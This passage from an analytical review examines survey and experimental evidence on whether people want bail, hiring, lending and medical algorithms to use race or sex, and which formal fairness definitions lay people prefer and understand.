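Some people want algorithms to ignore race because they think it is wrong to sort anyone by race, whatever the result. Others expect an algorithm that knows a defendant's race to treat Black defendants worse, and would hide race to protect them. Both groups would say no if a survey simply asked whether an algorithm should use race. They would disagree only when ignoring race does harm, so several studies have asked people about such cases.

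### Two reasons for using a group label

A court or a clinic can use a group label to predict better or to favour a group. An invented bail case shows the difference. Suppose police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let White men go for the same offences. A court has 100 Black and 100 White defendants with three prior arrests each, and 20 of the Black defendants and 40 of the White defendants would reoffend if released. A race-blind score that relies on arrests gives all 200 a 30% risk of reoffending. If the court detains everyone whose risk is above 25%, it detains all 200, including 80 Black defendants who would not have reoffended. A race-aware score gives the Black defendants a 20% risk and the White defendants a 40% risk, so the court releases the Black defendants and still detains the White defendants.

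The cut-off in this example is 25% for everybody, and race only improves the estimate of risk. To favour Black defendants, the court would also have to release those with a 30% risk while detaining White defendants with the same risk.

Better prediction doesn't always help the disadvantaged group, either. With a cut-off of 35%, the race-blind court would have released all 200 defendants. A court using the race-aware score would still have released the Black defendants but detained the White ones.

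The two aims can also conflict. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city where 5,000 White and 5,000 Black residents have court dates and the city has $10,000 for rides to the courthouse. Black residents live farther away on average, so their rides cost more. If the city tries to get as many people to court as possible, it gains about 730 appearances, and roughly 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives Black residents half of the rides, it gains 710, about 20 fewer. In that case the city would be using race to share out a benefit, not to improve a prediction.

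### An experiment on race and gender in bail decisions

Nyarko and colleagues ran the main experiment on why people want blind algorithms. In July 2020 they surveyed a sample of 1,009 American adults that matched the population in sex, age and ethnicity. Participants read about pretrial detention and then chose between two tools for assessing a defendant's risk, one that ignored race and one that used it. Half of them answered the same question about gender. Participants could prefer either tool strongly or slightly.

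Of those who read nothing more, 90% preferred the race-blind tool, including 76% who strongly preferred it, and 65% preferred the gender-blind tool. Only 126 people were in this condition, about 63 for each question, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the 90% figure and about 12 for the 65% figure.

Another 120 people first read a short passage summarising the argument of "some experts". According to the race version, police arrest Black men for minor violations but let White men go, so three prior arrests indicate less danger in a Black defendant than in a White one. A race-blind algorithm therefore overestimates the risk from Black defendants and, the passage concluded, "discriminates on the basis of race". The gender version made the same argument from the fact that women are less likely than men to commit violent crimes after release.

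Nyarko and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the tool that uses the label). Without the passage, the average for race was about −2.2, judging by the percentages above. With it, the averages for both race and gender were close to zero, and the data no longer showed a preference for the blind tool. The shift for race was large and very unlikely to be due to chance, while the shift for gender was only just significant (p = 0.048).

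Nyarko and colleagues describe people who had read the passage as "largely ambivalent", but their average answer would also be near zero if half strongly preferred one tool and half the other. The averages are also imprecise, because only about 60 people read each passage. If most of them gave strong answers, the true average could be up to three quarters of a point higher or lower.

Over the next two months, Nyarko and colleagues surveyed 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers, and the passage had a similar effect on them. The researchers had not expected this of the lawyers, since lawyers have been among the most vocal defenders of blindness as an ethical requirement. Only 50 to 60 people in each profession read each version, so the professions could still differ moderately.

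#### When people saw release rates

A larger group of 613 people saw numbers instead of an argument. The blind tool always released 50 of every 100 Black defendants and 50 of every 100 White defendants. For every 100 defendants of each race, the race-specific tool released 30 Black and 70 White defendants, 45 and 55, 50 and 50, 55 and 45, or 70 and 30. The gender versions used the same numbers for women and men.

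Support for the tool that used race or sex rose with the share of Black or female defendants it released, so results mattered to people. But the race-specific tool got more support with the passage, which gave no release rates, than it did even when it released 70 Black defendants.

Nyarko and colleagues do not know why, and guess that readers related more easily to the examples in the passage. Another possible explanation is that people distinguish accuracy from favour. In the passage, using race corrects an error. In the numerical version, the blind tool treats the two groups equally, and the race-specific tool creates a gap of 40 percentage points for no stated reason. Participants were told nothing about accuracy or public safety, so they had little reason to see the gap as anything but a preference for one group.

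People's explanations fit this reading. Many of those who read the passage and preferred the race-specific tool wrote that it would predict better. One thought it would "do a better job at predicting those who pose a risk". Only two clearly gave a higher release rate for Black defendants as their reason. Nyarko and colleagues suggest that people avoid giving such reasons because others see them as less legitimate, but people may also have meant what they wrote.

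#### What people assumed before they read anything

People who learned that the race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants gave almost the same answers as people who had learned nothing about its effects. Nyarko and colleagues infer that most people already assume a tool that uses race will have this effect. This is plausible, but the average answer was −2.2 on a scale that ends at −3, so bad news could not have lowered it much. The same answers could also come from people who object to using race regardless of the effect.

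The gender results support the inference better. In the group that read nothing, 55% of those who preferred the gender-specific tool mentioned that women commit fewer crimes, so they evidently expected the label to help women. Telling people that it would do the opposite changed the answers somewhat.

### Whether the passage revealed people's reasons or persuaded them

After choosing a tool, participants read two arguments for leaving race or gender out and picked the one closer to their own view. The process argument was that categorising people is wrong and everyone deserves to be treated as an individual. The results argument was that using race or gender could lead courts to detain more Black or female defendants. Among people who had read nothing beforehand, 25% chose the results argument, compared with 32% of everyone else.

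Nyarko and colleagues call these people "closet consequentialists". A consequentialist judges a rule by its results, but hardly any of them had mentioned results in their own words. Without the passage, they disliked group-specific tools about as much as other people did, but the passage shifted their views further in favour of these tools than it shifted other people's.

However, both arguments began by opposing the use of the label, so someone who had just come to prefer the race-specific tool had to pick whichever argument against it was closer to their view. Participants also picked after reading the passage, so it could have influenced their choice, although the small difference between 25% and 32% suggests that it had little effect.

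People who chose the argument about process also became more favourable to group-specific tools. Some may never have held an absolute rule against considering race or sex. Others may have kept their principle but changed their minds about what it requires. For example, someone who wants courts to treat defendants as individuals may decide, after reading the passage, that a race-blind score misreads an individual Black defendant's record, and so support the race-aware tool for a reason of process.

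The passage also gave only one side, with the authority of experts and a moral verdict at the end. Some readers may have deferred to the experts or guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. The release rates changed the results without supplying an argument, so they are a cleaner test of whether people already cared about results. They moved support for the race-specific tool less than the passage did, so part of the passage's effect was probably persuasion. Participants answered within minutes, so how long the effect lasted is unknown.

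Even so, if 90% of people had firmly believed that using race is always wrong, reading two paragraphs should not have brought the average close to zero. Information about past injustice had no detectable effect on ratings of affirmative algorithms in the hiring and bail experiments by Lima and colleagues. That information described a wrong but, unlike the passage about arrests, did not explain how an algorithm would correct it.

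### Accuracy as a reason to use race

Later papers often cite a finding that the share of people who consider race a fair input doubles, from 21% to 42%, if it makes predictions more accurate. It comes from *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, a 2016 workshop paper by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, who asked 100 American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk about nine pieces of information that a court could use to predict reoffending. The workers said whether each one was fair to use, whether it was fair if it improved accuracy, and whether it was fair if it made Black people more likely than White people to get a higher risk assessment. The table shows the results for five of the nine.

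| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Fair if more accurate | Fair if it raises Black people's assessed risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

About a fifth of the workers, then, accepted the use of race only if it improved accuracy, but 58% still did not call it fair. Opinion on using gender shifted more, from clear rejection to a small majority in favour. The question did not say who would benefit from the extra accuracy, whereas the passage about arrests said that Black defendants would. Some of the 58% might have accepted the use of race if they had been told that it would benefit Black defendants.

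The same people answered all three questions in turn, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern using the same format, with 200 workers for each of two tasks, predicting reoffending and predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had an illegal weapon. This time the researchers removed inconsistent answers, such as calling an input fair in general but unfair if it improved accuracy. Fewer than 5% of workers gave such answers, but removing them guarantees that, in the remaining data, improved accuracy can only raise acceptance. Very conservative workers considered more of the inputs fair than very liberal ones did, and liberals reacted more strongly to news of a racial disparity.

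The condition "if it improves accuracy" may also be hard to meet. In the 2018 analysis of the COMPAS data, a model that used only the defendant's age and number of prior offences was about as accurate as any other, and adding the remaining inputs, including race, made little difference. Someone who accepts the use of race when it improves accuracy could therefore still have no reason to want it in that model.

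### Blindness against equal treatment of groups

*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) showed each of 502 Mechanical Turk workers two imperfect models to compare for deciding whether to grant bail to people charged with non-violent crimes. In half of the possible pairings, one model used race and achieved some kind of equality between Black and White defendants, while the other ignored race and left a gap. For example, the race-aware model might give both groups a 53% chance of bail, while the race-blind model gave one group 65% and the other 41%. In other pairings, the race-aware model instead equalized accuracy or the rate of mistaken bail denials.

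None of these comparisons found a statistically significant preference for either model. In each, at least 24% of participants probably or definitely preferred the race-blind model, and at least 24% the race-aware one. Harrison and colleagues report at most a weak, non-significant preference, so Nyarko and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the study as finding a general preference for blind algorithms, even if these lead to disparities in accuracy or outcomes.

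In the study's clearest result, which did not involve race as an input, 54% to 57% of participants preferred a model with equal rates of mistaken bail denials, while only 15% to 18% preferred one with equal accuracy. This result gives a very different impression of the study's findings than Nyarko and colleagues' summary does.

Each comparison had about 42 participants, enough to detect a 90% majority for blindness but possibly too few to detect a moderate preference. The samples and questions differ from those of Nyarko and colleagues, but the contrast suggests that the near-consensus for race-blind tools depends on not telling people what is lost by ignoring race. One participant thought equal accuracy across races made it "justified" to use race, while another wanted race left out because it was irrelevant to the decision.

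Many participants also seem to have taken "no knowledge of the race of the subjects" to mean that race had no influence. Only 6% of explanations of race-blind models that left a gap treated the gap as a sign that race had come in some other way. People who overlook stand-ins for race, such as postcodes, will overestimate what blindness achieves.

Harrison and colleagues also varied which group the gap hurt. When a race-blind model granted bail to more Black defendants than White ones, 81% of participants called it mostly or completely fair, compared with 51% when it granted bail to more White defendants. The difference was not significant after correction for the study's many comparisons, so it is at most weak evidence that people approve of blindness partly for its results.

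### Race in medical calculators

Medicine offers a comparison, because doctors have openly used race in formulas for years. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) recounts how medical societies began to reconsider this in 2019. One result was that an equation that averages across races replaced the race-specific equations for lung function. Using race in the old kidney formula hurt a disadvantaged group. The formula allowed Black patients higher levels of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. According to Scientific American, this meant that fewer Black people were diagnosed with kidney disease and fewer were eligible for transplants.

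The public is much less opposed to using race in medicine than in bail decisions. Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, surveyed 1,750 American adults and weighted the answers to represent the country. About 80% preferred that their physician use all available information, including race, and 20% preferred that the physician exclude it. Only 22% agreed that a doctor should never use their race, while 50% disagreed.

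The first question probably overstates support for using race, since it groups race with everything else a doctor might know. Adibi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine*, asked 994 people in 43 countries about specific calculators for lung function, kidney function and heart disease. Depending on the calculator, 40.0% to 47.6% preferred the race-specific version and 16.7% to 28.2% the race-free one. For each calculator, at least 24% chose neither. The participants were volunteers with a median age of 32, recruited in roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic categories, so the percentages do not represent any country's population.

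In the American survey, opposition to including race varied by racial group. About 29% of Black and 30% of Hispanic respondents wanted physicians to exclude race, compared with 17% of Asian and 17% of White respondents. Large majorities of every group still preferred to include it. Adibi, Le and colleagues found no such difference, and their results also held among people who had experienced racism in healthcare.

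Diao and colleagues' respondents were much more comfortable with doctors using race when the doctors were open about it. Of these respondents, 8% were uncomfortable if physicians discussed how and why they were using race, and 31% if physicians used it without asking. Fewer than 9% remembered a doctor ever telling them that race had played a part in a decision about their care. Researchers at Boston University also found that most patients don't know about the practice, according to Medical Xpress' *Most patients unaware of how race is used to make risk assessments* (2023).

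Replacing race with social information may not reassure patients. When asked about a hypothetical cancer calculator, 39% of Americans were uncomfortable with it using income and 22% with zip codes, but only 9% with race. Participants in the multinational survey were also much more comfortable with race than with postcodes. But people may accept a doctor considering their ancestry and still doubt that the categories on a form capture it. In the same survey, the share who did not think the racial categories represented them well ranged from 22% for a fracture risk calculator to 43% for a heart disease calculator.

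#### How much accuracy is at stake

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, measured what patients gain when a risk calculator includes race. They took established race-aware models, assumed these were accurate, and averaged race out of them. The resulting race-blind scores underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer and overestimated Asian patients' risk of breast and lung cancer. But 95% to 98% of people would have received the same recommendation either way, because most people's risk was far from the cut-off.

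The people whose recommendation did change gained little. Let the benefit of treating someone who has the disease be 1, and let c be the cost of treating anyone. Treating a person whose risk is r then yields, on average,

r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c.

Treatment is worthwhile when r is greater than c, so c is the correct cut-off, and a person just above it gains almost nothing from treatment. In the earlier diabetes example, the race-blind model put Asian patients with a true risk of about 2% below the 1.5% cut-off for screening. By this formula, screening 1,000 such patients is worth as much as finding five cases with none of the downsides of screening. Failing to screen them is a real loss, but a smaller one than the error in the score might suggest.

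Including race can bring larger gains when treatment is scarce. If a health system could give statins, which lower cholesterol, only to the riskiest quarter of people, many patients who missed out would have risks well above the level at which treatment is worthwhile. Coots and colleagues estimate that Black patients would then gain about 80 per 10,000 from including race, measured in the same units. Without such a limit, no racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

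### Why medicine differs from bail

People accept the use of race more readily in medicine than in bail decisions, but the size of the benefit from an accurate score does not explain why. A patient near the cut-off loses little from a wrong recommendation, while a defendant just above a bail cut-off loses their freedom. If people cared only about how much an accurate score helps the person being scored, they should be more willing to use race in bail decisions than in medicine.

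A better explanation is that people expect doctors to use race to help them and courts to use it against them. Defendants also cannot refuse detention the way patients can often refuse a test. Participants in the bail experiment connected race with racial profiling, and one called a deliberately "racially based" tool "biased and wrong". Medical uses of race can also harm Black patients, as the kidney formula shows. This may be one reason why Black Americans are more wary of such uses than White Americans are, though most patients have probably never heard of the formula.

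People may also think race is relevant to disease in a way it isn't to crime. In the 2018 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people considered information fairer to use the more directly it related to the prediction. Patients may know that some diseases are more common in some populations, whereas a claim that one race is more dangerous sounds like prejudice. The passage about arrests didn't include that claim. Its argument was that police treat Black men differently, so race helps a court interpret the record.

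Some of the difference may come from the questions. The American medical survey asked people about their own doctor and their own care, while the bail studies asked about defendants, whom most participants probably imagined as other people. The medical question also had people choose between more and less information, while the bail question had them choose between two rival tools. None of these surveys asked the same people the same question about both settings, so the size of the difference is uncertain even if its direction is fairly clear.

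### What support for accuracy says about affirmative algorithms

Somebody who accepts the use of race in a lung function test because it improves the result may not accept a lower hiring cut-off for a disadvantaged group. The medical surveys therefore provide almost no evidence about support for affirmative algorithms, but they do show that few people think race or sex should be ignored for every purpose.

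The bail results are more relevant, because an accurate tool can also be affirmative, depending on what "similar" means. In the invented example at the start of this section, the race-aware score led the court to release Black defendants and detain White defendants with the same number of arrests. That algorithm is affirmative if defendants are compared by their records, and fair if they are compared by their actual risk.

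Lima and colleagues defined similar defendants by their charges and records, and gave no reason for the affirmative algorithm's preference. Their participants rated it about as poorly as the discriminatory algorithm. People who read Nyarko and colleagues' passage, which gave a reason for using race, on average no longer opposed using it. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the different responses to the reason alone. But some people who disliked the affirmative bail algorithm might have accepted the same decisions as a correction for biased arrests.

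Nyarko and colleagues propose that developers build each tool with and without the label, and use the version with the label only if it leaves the protected group better off. Someone who cared only about accuracy would use the label whichever group gained. This policy would use an accurate label when it helps Black defendants and discard an equally accurate one when it hurts them, so it mildly favours them. Many people may make the same distinction, since only 17% of the workers in the 2016 survey thought it fair to use race if it raised Black people's assessed risk. But that question did not mention accuracy, so we cannot tell from it how many of them would give up a better prediction to protect a disadvantaged group.

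## Which formal definitions people choose and understand

After deciding whether a tool may use race or sex, developers must still decide what it should equalise between groups. They could equalise the share of people who get a favourable decision (demographic parity), the error rates (as in equalized odds), or the chances of people with similar records. Studies that asked lay people to choose have produced different results. Demographic parity came first in one experiment and equalized odds in another, while French respondents in an international survey most often chose a rule based only on numbers of people.

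### Equal results or equal mistakes

Demographic parity best matched participants' judgments in an experiment that didn't explain the definition to them. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed Mechanical Turk workers two algorithms' predictions for the same ten invented people, along with each person's race, sex and true outcome. The workers said which algorithm was more discriminatory and why, and did this up to 20 times. One hundred workers judged predictions of future crime, and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer.

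An invented test with two groups of five people shows how an answer can reveal a definition.

| | Group X | Group Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Algorithm 1 flags | 2 reoffenders | 1 reoffender and 1 other person |
| Algorithm 2 flags | 3 reoffenders and 2 other people | 1 reoffender |

Srivastava and colleagues only compared algorithms of equal accuracy, so each algorithm makes two mistakes. Algorithm 1 flags two people in each group, but it misses a third of X's reoffenders and none of Y's. Algorithm 2 misses no reoffenders, but it flags everyone in X and only one person in Y. Workers who want equal results will call algorithm 2 more discriminatory, while those who want equal miss rates will call algorithm 1 more discriminatory.

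After each answer, a program updated the probability that the worker was following each of four definitions of fairness, then picked the next test to distinguish the most likely ones. The definitions were demographic parity, equal overall error rates, equal miss rates, and equal shares of false alarms among the people flagged. Demographic parity matched 80% of the workers for crime and 73% for cancer. No other definition matched more than 4%, and the remaining workers didn't clearly fit any of the four. Srivastava and colleagues had predicted that people would want equal false alarm or miss rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Politics made little difference, since demographic parity matched 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives for crime.

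However, the candidate definitions did not include equal false alarm rates, which were central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. In the invented test, a worker who cares about false alarms will also pick algorithm 2, because it flags both people in X who don't reoffend and none of the four in Y. The program would count that answer in favour of demographic parity. In a later version with 50 people per scenario, Srivastava and colleagues dropped demographic parity and added equal false alarm rates. For crime, equal false alarm rates matched the answers of 32% of participants, more than any other definition, but half of the participants' answers matched no definition. Concern about false alarms may therefore explain some of the original 80%, but probably not most of it.

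Equal error rates have been more popular when researchers explained the definitions. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each. They asked about a tool like the one Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help staff decide which child abuse hotline calls to investigate. For each of five characteristics, including the family's race and the child's age, participants said whether a fair tool must ignore the characteristic, must flag equal shares of each group, or must be as accurate for one group as for another in identifying both high-risk and low-risk cases.

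Participants endorsed equalized odds 67% of the time, demographic parity 43% and ignoring the characteristic 42%, and they could endorse all three. These figures are very imprecise because there were only 12 participants. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, eight supporters would be consistent with support anywhere from about 35% to 90% in a larger population.

Many participants liked the idea of flagging equal shares of each group but didn't think a tool was unfair if it failed to do so, because the groups' cases might differ. Many would also have accepted some difference in accuracy between groups to avoid making the tool less accurate overall. Only two of the 12 participants wanted the tool to ignore a child's age. One participant pointed out that a child too young to talk is at higher risk.

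Participants in hiring studies also tend to favour equal error rates. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) summarise an experiment by Sengewald and co-authors (2023) in which participants judged equal opportunity and equalized odds fairer than demographic parity for screening job candidates. *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* (2026), a survey of 51 people, found broad support both for excluding sensitive characteristics and for equal error rates, and mixed views of demographic parity when groups differ in their share of qualified people. A tool often can't both exclude sensitive characteristics and equalise error rates, and respondents who approve of both haven't said which they would give up.

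In medicine, *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) estimated how much weight people gave three standards when they judged a model's predictions against surgeons' decisions. For race, the weights were 0.44 for a standard resembling equalized odds, 0.42 for one resembling calibration, and 0.14 for one resembling demographic parity. For gender, the weights were closer together, at 0.31, 0.40 and 0.29 respectively.

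Some people may not have a single definition of fairness. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose among eight ready-made measures, or wrote their own, for each characteristic of a credit applicant. One participant used three different measures for credit history, gender and foreign-worker status, and a custom rule for the purpose of the loan. Equalized odds was among the less popular choices overall but the most popular for foreign-worker status.

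### Dividing a loan in proportion to merit

A lender can split its money between two applicants, whereas an employer can't usually split an interview. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, described two people who had each applied for a $50,000 loan, and a loan officer who had $50,000 to divide between them. Participants learned the two applicants' repayment rates and rated three decisions from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair). The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, give each applicant half, or divide the money in proportion to their rates. In the proportional split, applicants with rates r₁ and r₂ receive shares of

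r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

With rates of 70% and 40%, the applicant with the higher rate gets 70/110 of the money, about $31,800. With rates of 55% and 50%, that applicant gets about $26,200, slightly more than half.

Saxena and colleagues chose these decisions to test three definitions from computer science:

- **Treat similar people similarly.** This requires an equal split if the two applicants count as alike. Otherwise it depends on how the lender measures similarity.
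- **Never favour a worse applicant over a better one.** This permits all three decisions, because the better applicant always gets at least as much.
- **Calibrated fairness.** This requires the proportional split. Despite the name, it differs from calibration, which concerns whether a score means the same thing in every group.

None of the three definitions mentions groups. In the first experiment, 200 Mechanical Turk workers each saw one of four pairs of rates: 55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%. They rated the proportional split fairer than the equal split for every pair. For the first two pairs, they also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate. They rated the equal split fairer than giving everything to that applicant only when the rates were 55% and 50%.

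Saxena and colleagues conclude that people prefer calibrated fairness. The ratings show which divisions people like, but are weaker evidence of which definition of fairness they hold, because someone who believes only that the worse applicant should never get more than the better one could still like the proportional division best.

A second experiment, with 1,800 people, added race. One applicant was Black and the other white, both were men, and the higher repayment rate was randomly assigned to one of them. The proportional split remained the favourite whichever applicant was stronger, but race affected how people ranked the other two decisions. When the rates were 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%, and the stronger applicant was Black, participants thought giving him all the money was fairer than splitting it equally. When he was white, they didn't detectably prefer either decision. With rates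 of 70% and 40%, they rated the equal split as fairer than giving everything to the stronger applicant only if he was white.

Saxena and colleagues see some support for affirmative action in these results. The design suits that question because it swaps the two applicants' races and keeps everything else the same, so any change in the ratings must come from race. But the Black applicant who got all the money also had a much better repayment record, and no pair had equal repayment rates, so the experiment didn't test whether people would favour him over an equally reliable white applicant. The claim also relies on finding a significant difference when the stronger applicant was Black and no significant difference when he was white, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether race changed the size of the difference.

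### A survey in four countries

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States. They explained four rules in everyday language, with pictures, and asked which was most appropriate in three settings: hiring men and women, giving awards to male and female employees, and giving art prizes to students with and without artist parents. The rules were demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and an equal-number rule, which required the same number of people from each group regardless of how many had applied. If 100 women and 50 men apply for 30 jobs, for example, demographic parity means hiring 20 women and 10 men, while the equal-number rule means hiring 15 of each.

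Equal opportunity was the most common choice in Japan and the United States, equalized odds in China, and equal numbers in France. Country made more difference than gender or religion. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the French chose equal numbers because they are used to policies that aim for balanced representation at work. This explanation fits gender better than race, since French law kept the researchers from asking respondents about their ethnicity.

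They also mention that people may have chosen equal numbers because it was the easiest rule to understand and came first on the list. That explanation is hard to dismiss, because most people in the survey didn't understand the rules. The analysis includes only those who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly: 512 people in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 241 in France. If every question had four options, as the first two did, about 11% of people who guessed every answer would pass. In the worst case, if everyone who failed had guessed every answer, about 97 of the 241 French respondents would have passed by guessing.

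The English questionnaire also seems to describe demographic parity incorrectly. Its introduction to the rule, which it calls "Equal Ratio", repeats the description of the equal-number rule, including the example of choosing 100 men and 100 women. This may be a copying error that appears only in the published appendix. If American respondents saw it, they chose between two rules with the same description, so their low support for demographic parity means little.

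Between 30% and 40% of respondents in each country chose the same rule in all three settings. Random choice among four rules would produce about 6%, so respondents did not choose completely at random. Still, most changed rules at least once.

### Why the studies disagree

The four main studies asked different questions about different material.

| Study | Question | What people judged | Options |
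| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Which algorithm is more discriminatory? | Predictions and true outcomes for ten people | One of two algorithms |
| Saxena and colleagues | How fair is each decision? | Repayment rates of two applicants | Ratings of three ways to divide a loan |
| Cheng and colleagues | Must a fair tool do this? | Explanations of three definitions | Yes or no to each |
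| Sasaki and colleagues | Which rule is most appropriate? | Explanations of four rules | One rule, or "Other" |

So far, the differences between studies' results seem to depend at least as much on how people were asked as on the setting. Researchers often attribute them to the setting; Kandul and colleagues, for example, call preferences between definitions highly context-specific. But when a single study varied the setting, the overall results changed little. Srivastava and colleagues got almost the same answer for crime as for cancer, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the effect of their three settings as small. Each study covered only a narrow range of settings, so larger differences could still exist between, say, courts and art prizes.

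People accept more inequality for the sake of accuracy when the stakes are higher. Srivastava and colleagues offered a choice of three algorithms. The first was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of both. The third is the least accurate for both groups, so choosing it means accepting more mistakes in both to make their accuracy equal. More people favoured overall accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu, and when it affected prison time than when it affected a bail payment.

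The information Srivastava and colleagues showed workers in their main experiment probably increased support for demographic parity. A worker can check for equal results by counting the flagged people of each race, but checking for equal mistakes requires comparing every prediction with the true outcome. One worker explained a choice by saying that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", which ignores who actually did. Srivastava and colleagues also tested a version that calculated the gap under each definition for participants. Demographic parity then matched the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. They conclude that most participants still followed demographic parity, which isn't true of the cancer scenario. The groups were small, but providing the calculations seems to have reduced support for demographic parity in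 the cancer scenario.

A major objection to demographic parity is that it can require extra mistakes. Comparing only equally accurate algorithms also hid this objection. Respondents in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* disagreed about demographic parity. They judged it for groups with unequal shares of qualified people, where the objection applies.

People's views also depend on why they think a gap between groups exists. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) asked participants to rate three models: one that raised both groups to the better group's level of performance, one that set both at the average, and one that left the gap unchanged. Their ratings depended on the size of the gap and its perceived cause. If a study doesn't give a cause, participants have to guess, and two samples could rate the same model differently because they assume different causes.

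The options a survey offers also affect its results. Sasaki and colleagues offered four rules, none of which was to ignore the group. Many Japanese respondents answered "Other" for the art prize because they thought nobody should consider students' parents at all. If the survey had forced them to choose one of the four rules, it would have recorded a preference they didn't have.

The meaning of "fairness" varies between studies. Starke and colleagues found in their review that computer scientists sometimes use "procedural fairness" to refer only to which inputs an algorithm uses, while social scientists also include criteria such as consistency and whether someone can reverse a decision.

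### How well people understand the definitions

Saha and colleagues tested understanding directly by giving 147 Americans a demographic parity rule and asking nine questions about what it implied. One was whether the rule always lets a hiring manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because the most qualified applicants may not be spread evenly between the groups. The average score was 6.2 out of 9. About 39% of participants admitted relying at least partly on their own idea of the right decision instead of the rule, and they scored lower than those who used only the rule.

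A second study gave each of 349 people one of four rules. After Saha and colleagues dropped questions that turned out to measure understanding poorly, the average score on the rest was 53%. This is not impressive, since seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers and guessing would get more than 40% of the nine right. People's confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores.

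Scores were 14 percentage points higher among people with at least a bachelor's degree than among those who hadn't finished high school. Saha and colleagues find this worrying because they expect biased algorithms to harm marginalised people most, and people who don't understand a rule can't easily object to it.

The hardest rule to understand required employers to reject qualified men and qualified women at the same rate. People who read it scored 11 points lower than those who read the demographic parity rule. Several wrote that they couldn't see why a manager would turn down qualified people. This rule is the same as equal opportunity, but stated in terms of rejections instead of offers. If an employer rejects 20% of qualified applicants in each group, it accepts the other 80%. Sasaki and colleagues described equal opportunity as an equal chance for qualified candidates, and it was the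 most popular choice in two countries. People in the other study may therefore have struggled with the negative wording more than with the idea.

People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first study, those who criticised demographic parity in their own words averaged 7.0 correct answers, compared with 5.5 for those who approved of it. In the second study, the same tendency appeared across the four rules but was tiny. The correlation between understanding a rule and disliking it was 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

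Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may notice its trade-offs, or that people who don't understand it may fail to protest when they should. Education could also explain both results, since better-educated people understood more and might be more critical of any rule. The paper's simple correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, the correlations are a reason for caution about the success of demographic parity in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, where participants didn't have to think through what it would require.

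Kandul and colleagues tested a guide meant to help people choose a fairness measure. In their laboratory experiment, participants acted as an employment agency deciding who gets job coaching, using an algorithm's predictions of who would find work afterwards. The algorithm disadvantaged Black job seekers by every measure. Some participants picked a fairness measure without help. Others first used the guide to consider how much the coaching helped each person, which groups to compare and who deserved a place. The guide's users chose different measures from the other participants.

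This suggests that lay preferences between definitions are not very firm. Kandul and colleagues also argue that the guide leads to more informed and morally justified choices, which is harder to accept. The guide presented cost-effectiveness as a possible reason for unequal treatment, because the agency wastes $10,000 when it coaches someone who still can't find work. A guide that covered what the agency owed to people it had treated badly might have moved participants in another direction. People who change their answer after using a guide may understand the problem better, or they may just be following its emphasis.

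The published figures also contradict each other. According to the paper, 69% of white job seekers got coaching and would find work, and they made up 78% of all white job seekers who would find work with coaching. That implies that about 88% of white job seekers would find work with coaching and 12% would not. But the paper also gives 88% as the share who got coaching, which means that 19% got it and would not find work, more than the 12% possible. Most likely, one percentage uses the wrong total, so it is unclear how large a gap participants would have found under demographic parity or equal opportunity.

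### How lay categories match the formal definitions

Lima and colleagues describe the fair algorithm in their experiments in several ways. They write in the abstract that it decides "independently of demographic groups", and elsewhere that it equalises outcomes between groups. But the description participants read is closest to conditional parity, because it compares people with similar qualifications.

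An algorithm can have either conditional parity or group-blindness without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose ten graduates from each group apply for a job, and the employer accepts those who live nearby, eight from group A and three from group B. The rule is group-blind because it doesn't use the group label. But if having a degree is what makes applicants similar, the rule fails conditional parity because it accepts similar applicants at different rates. The employer could fix this by ignoring addresses. It could also keep using addresses and adjust for group, which would achieve conditional parity, but the rule would no longer be group-blind.

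The next table matches what a lay person might want with the closest formal definition.

| What a person might want | Closest formal definition | What the definition leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
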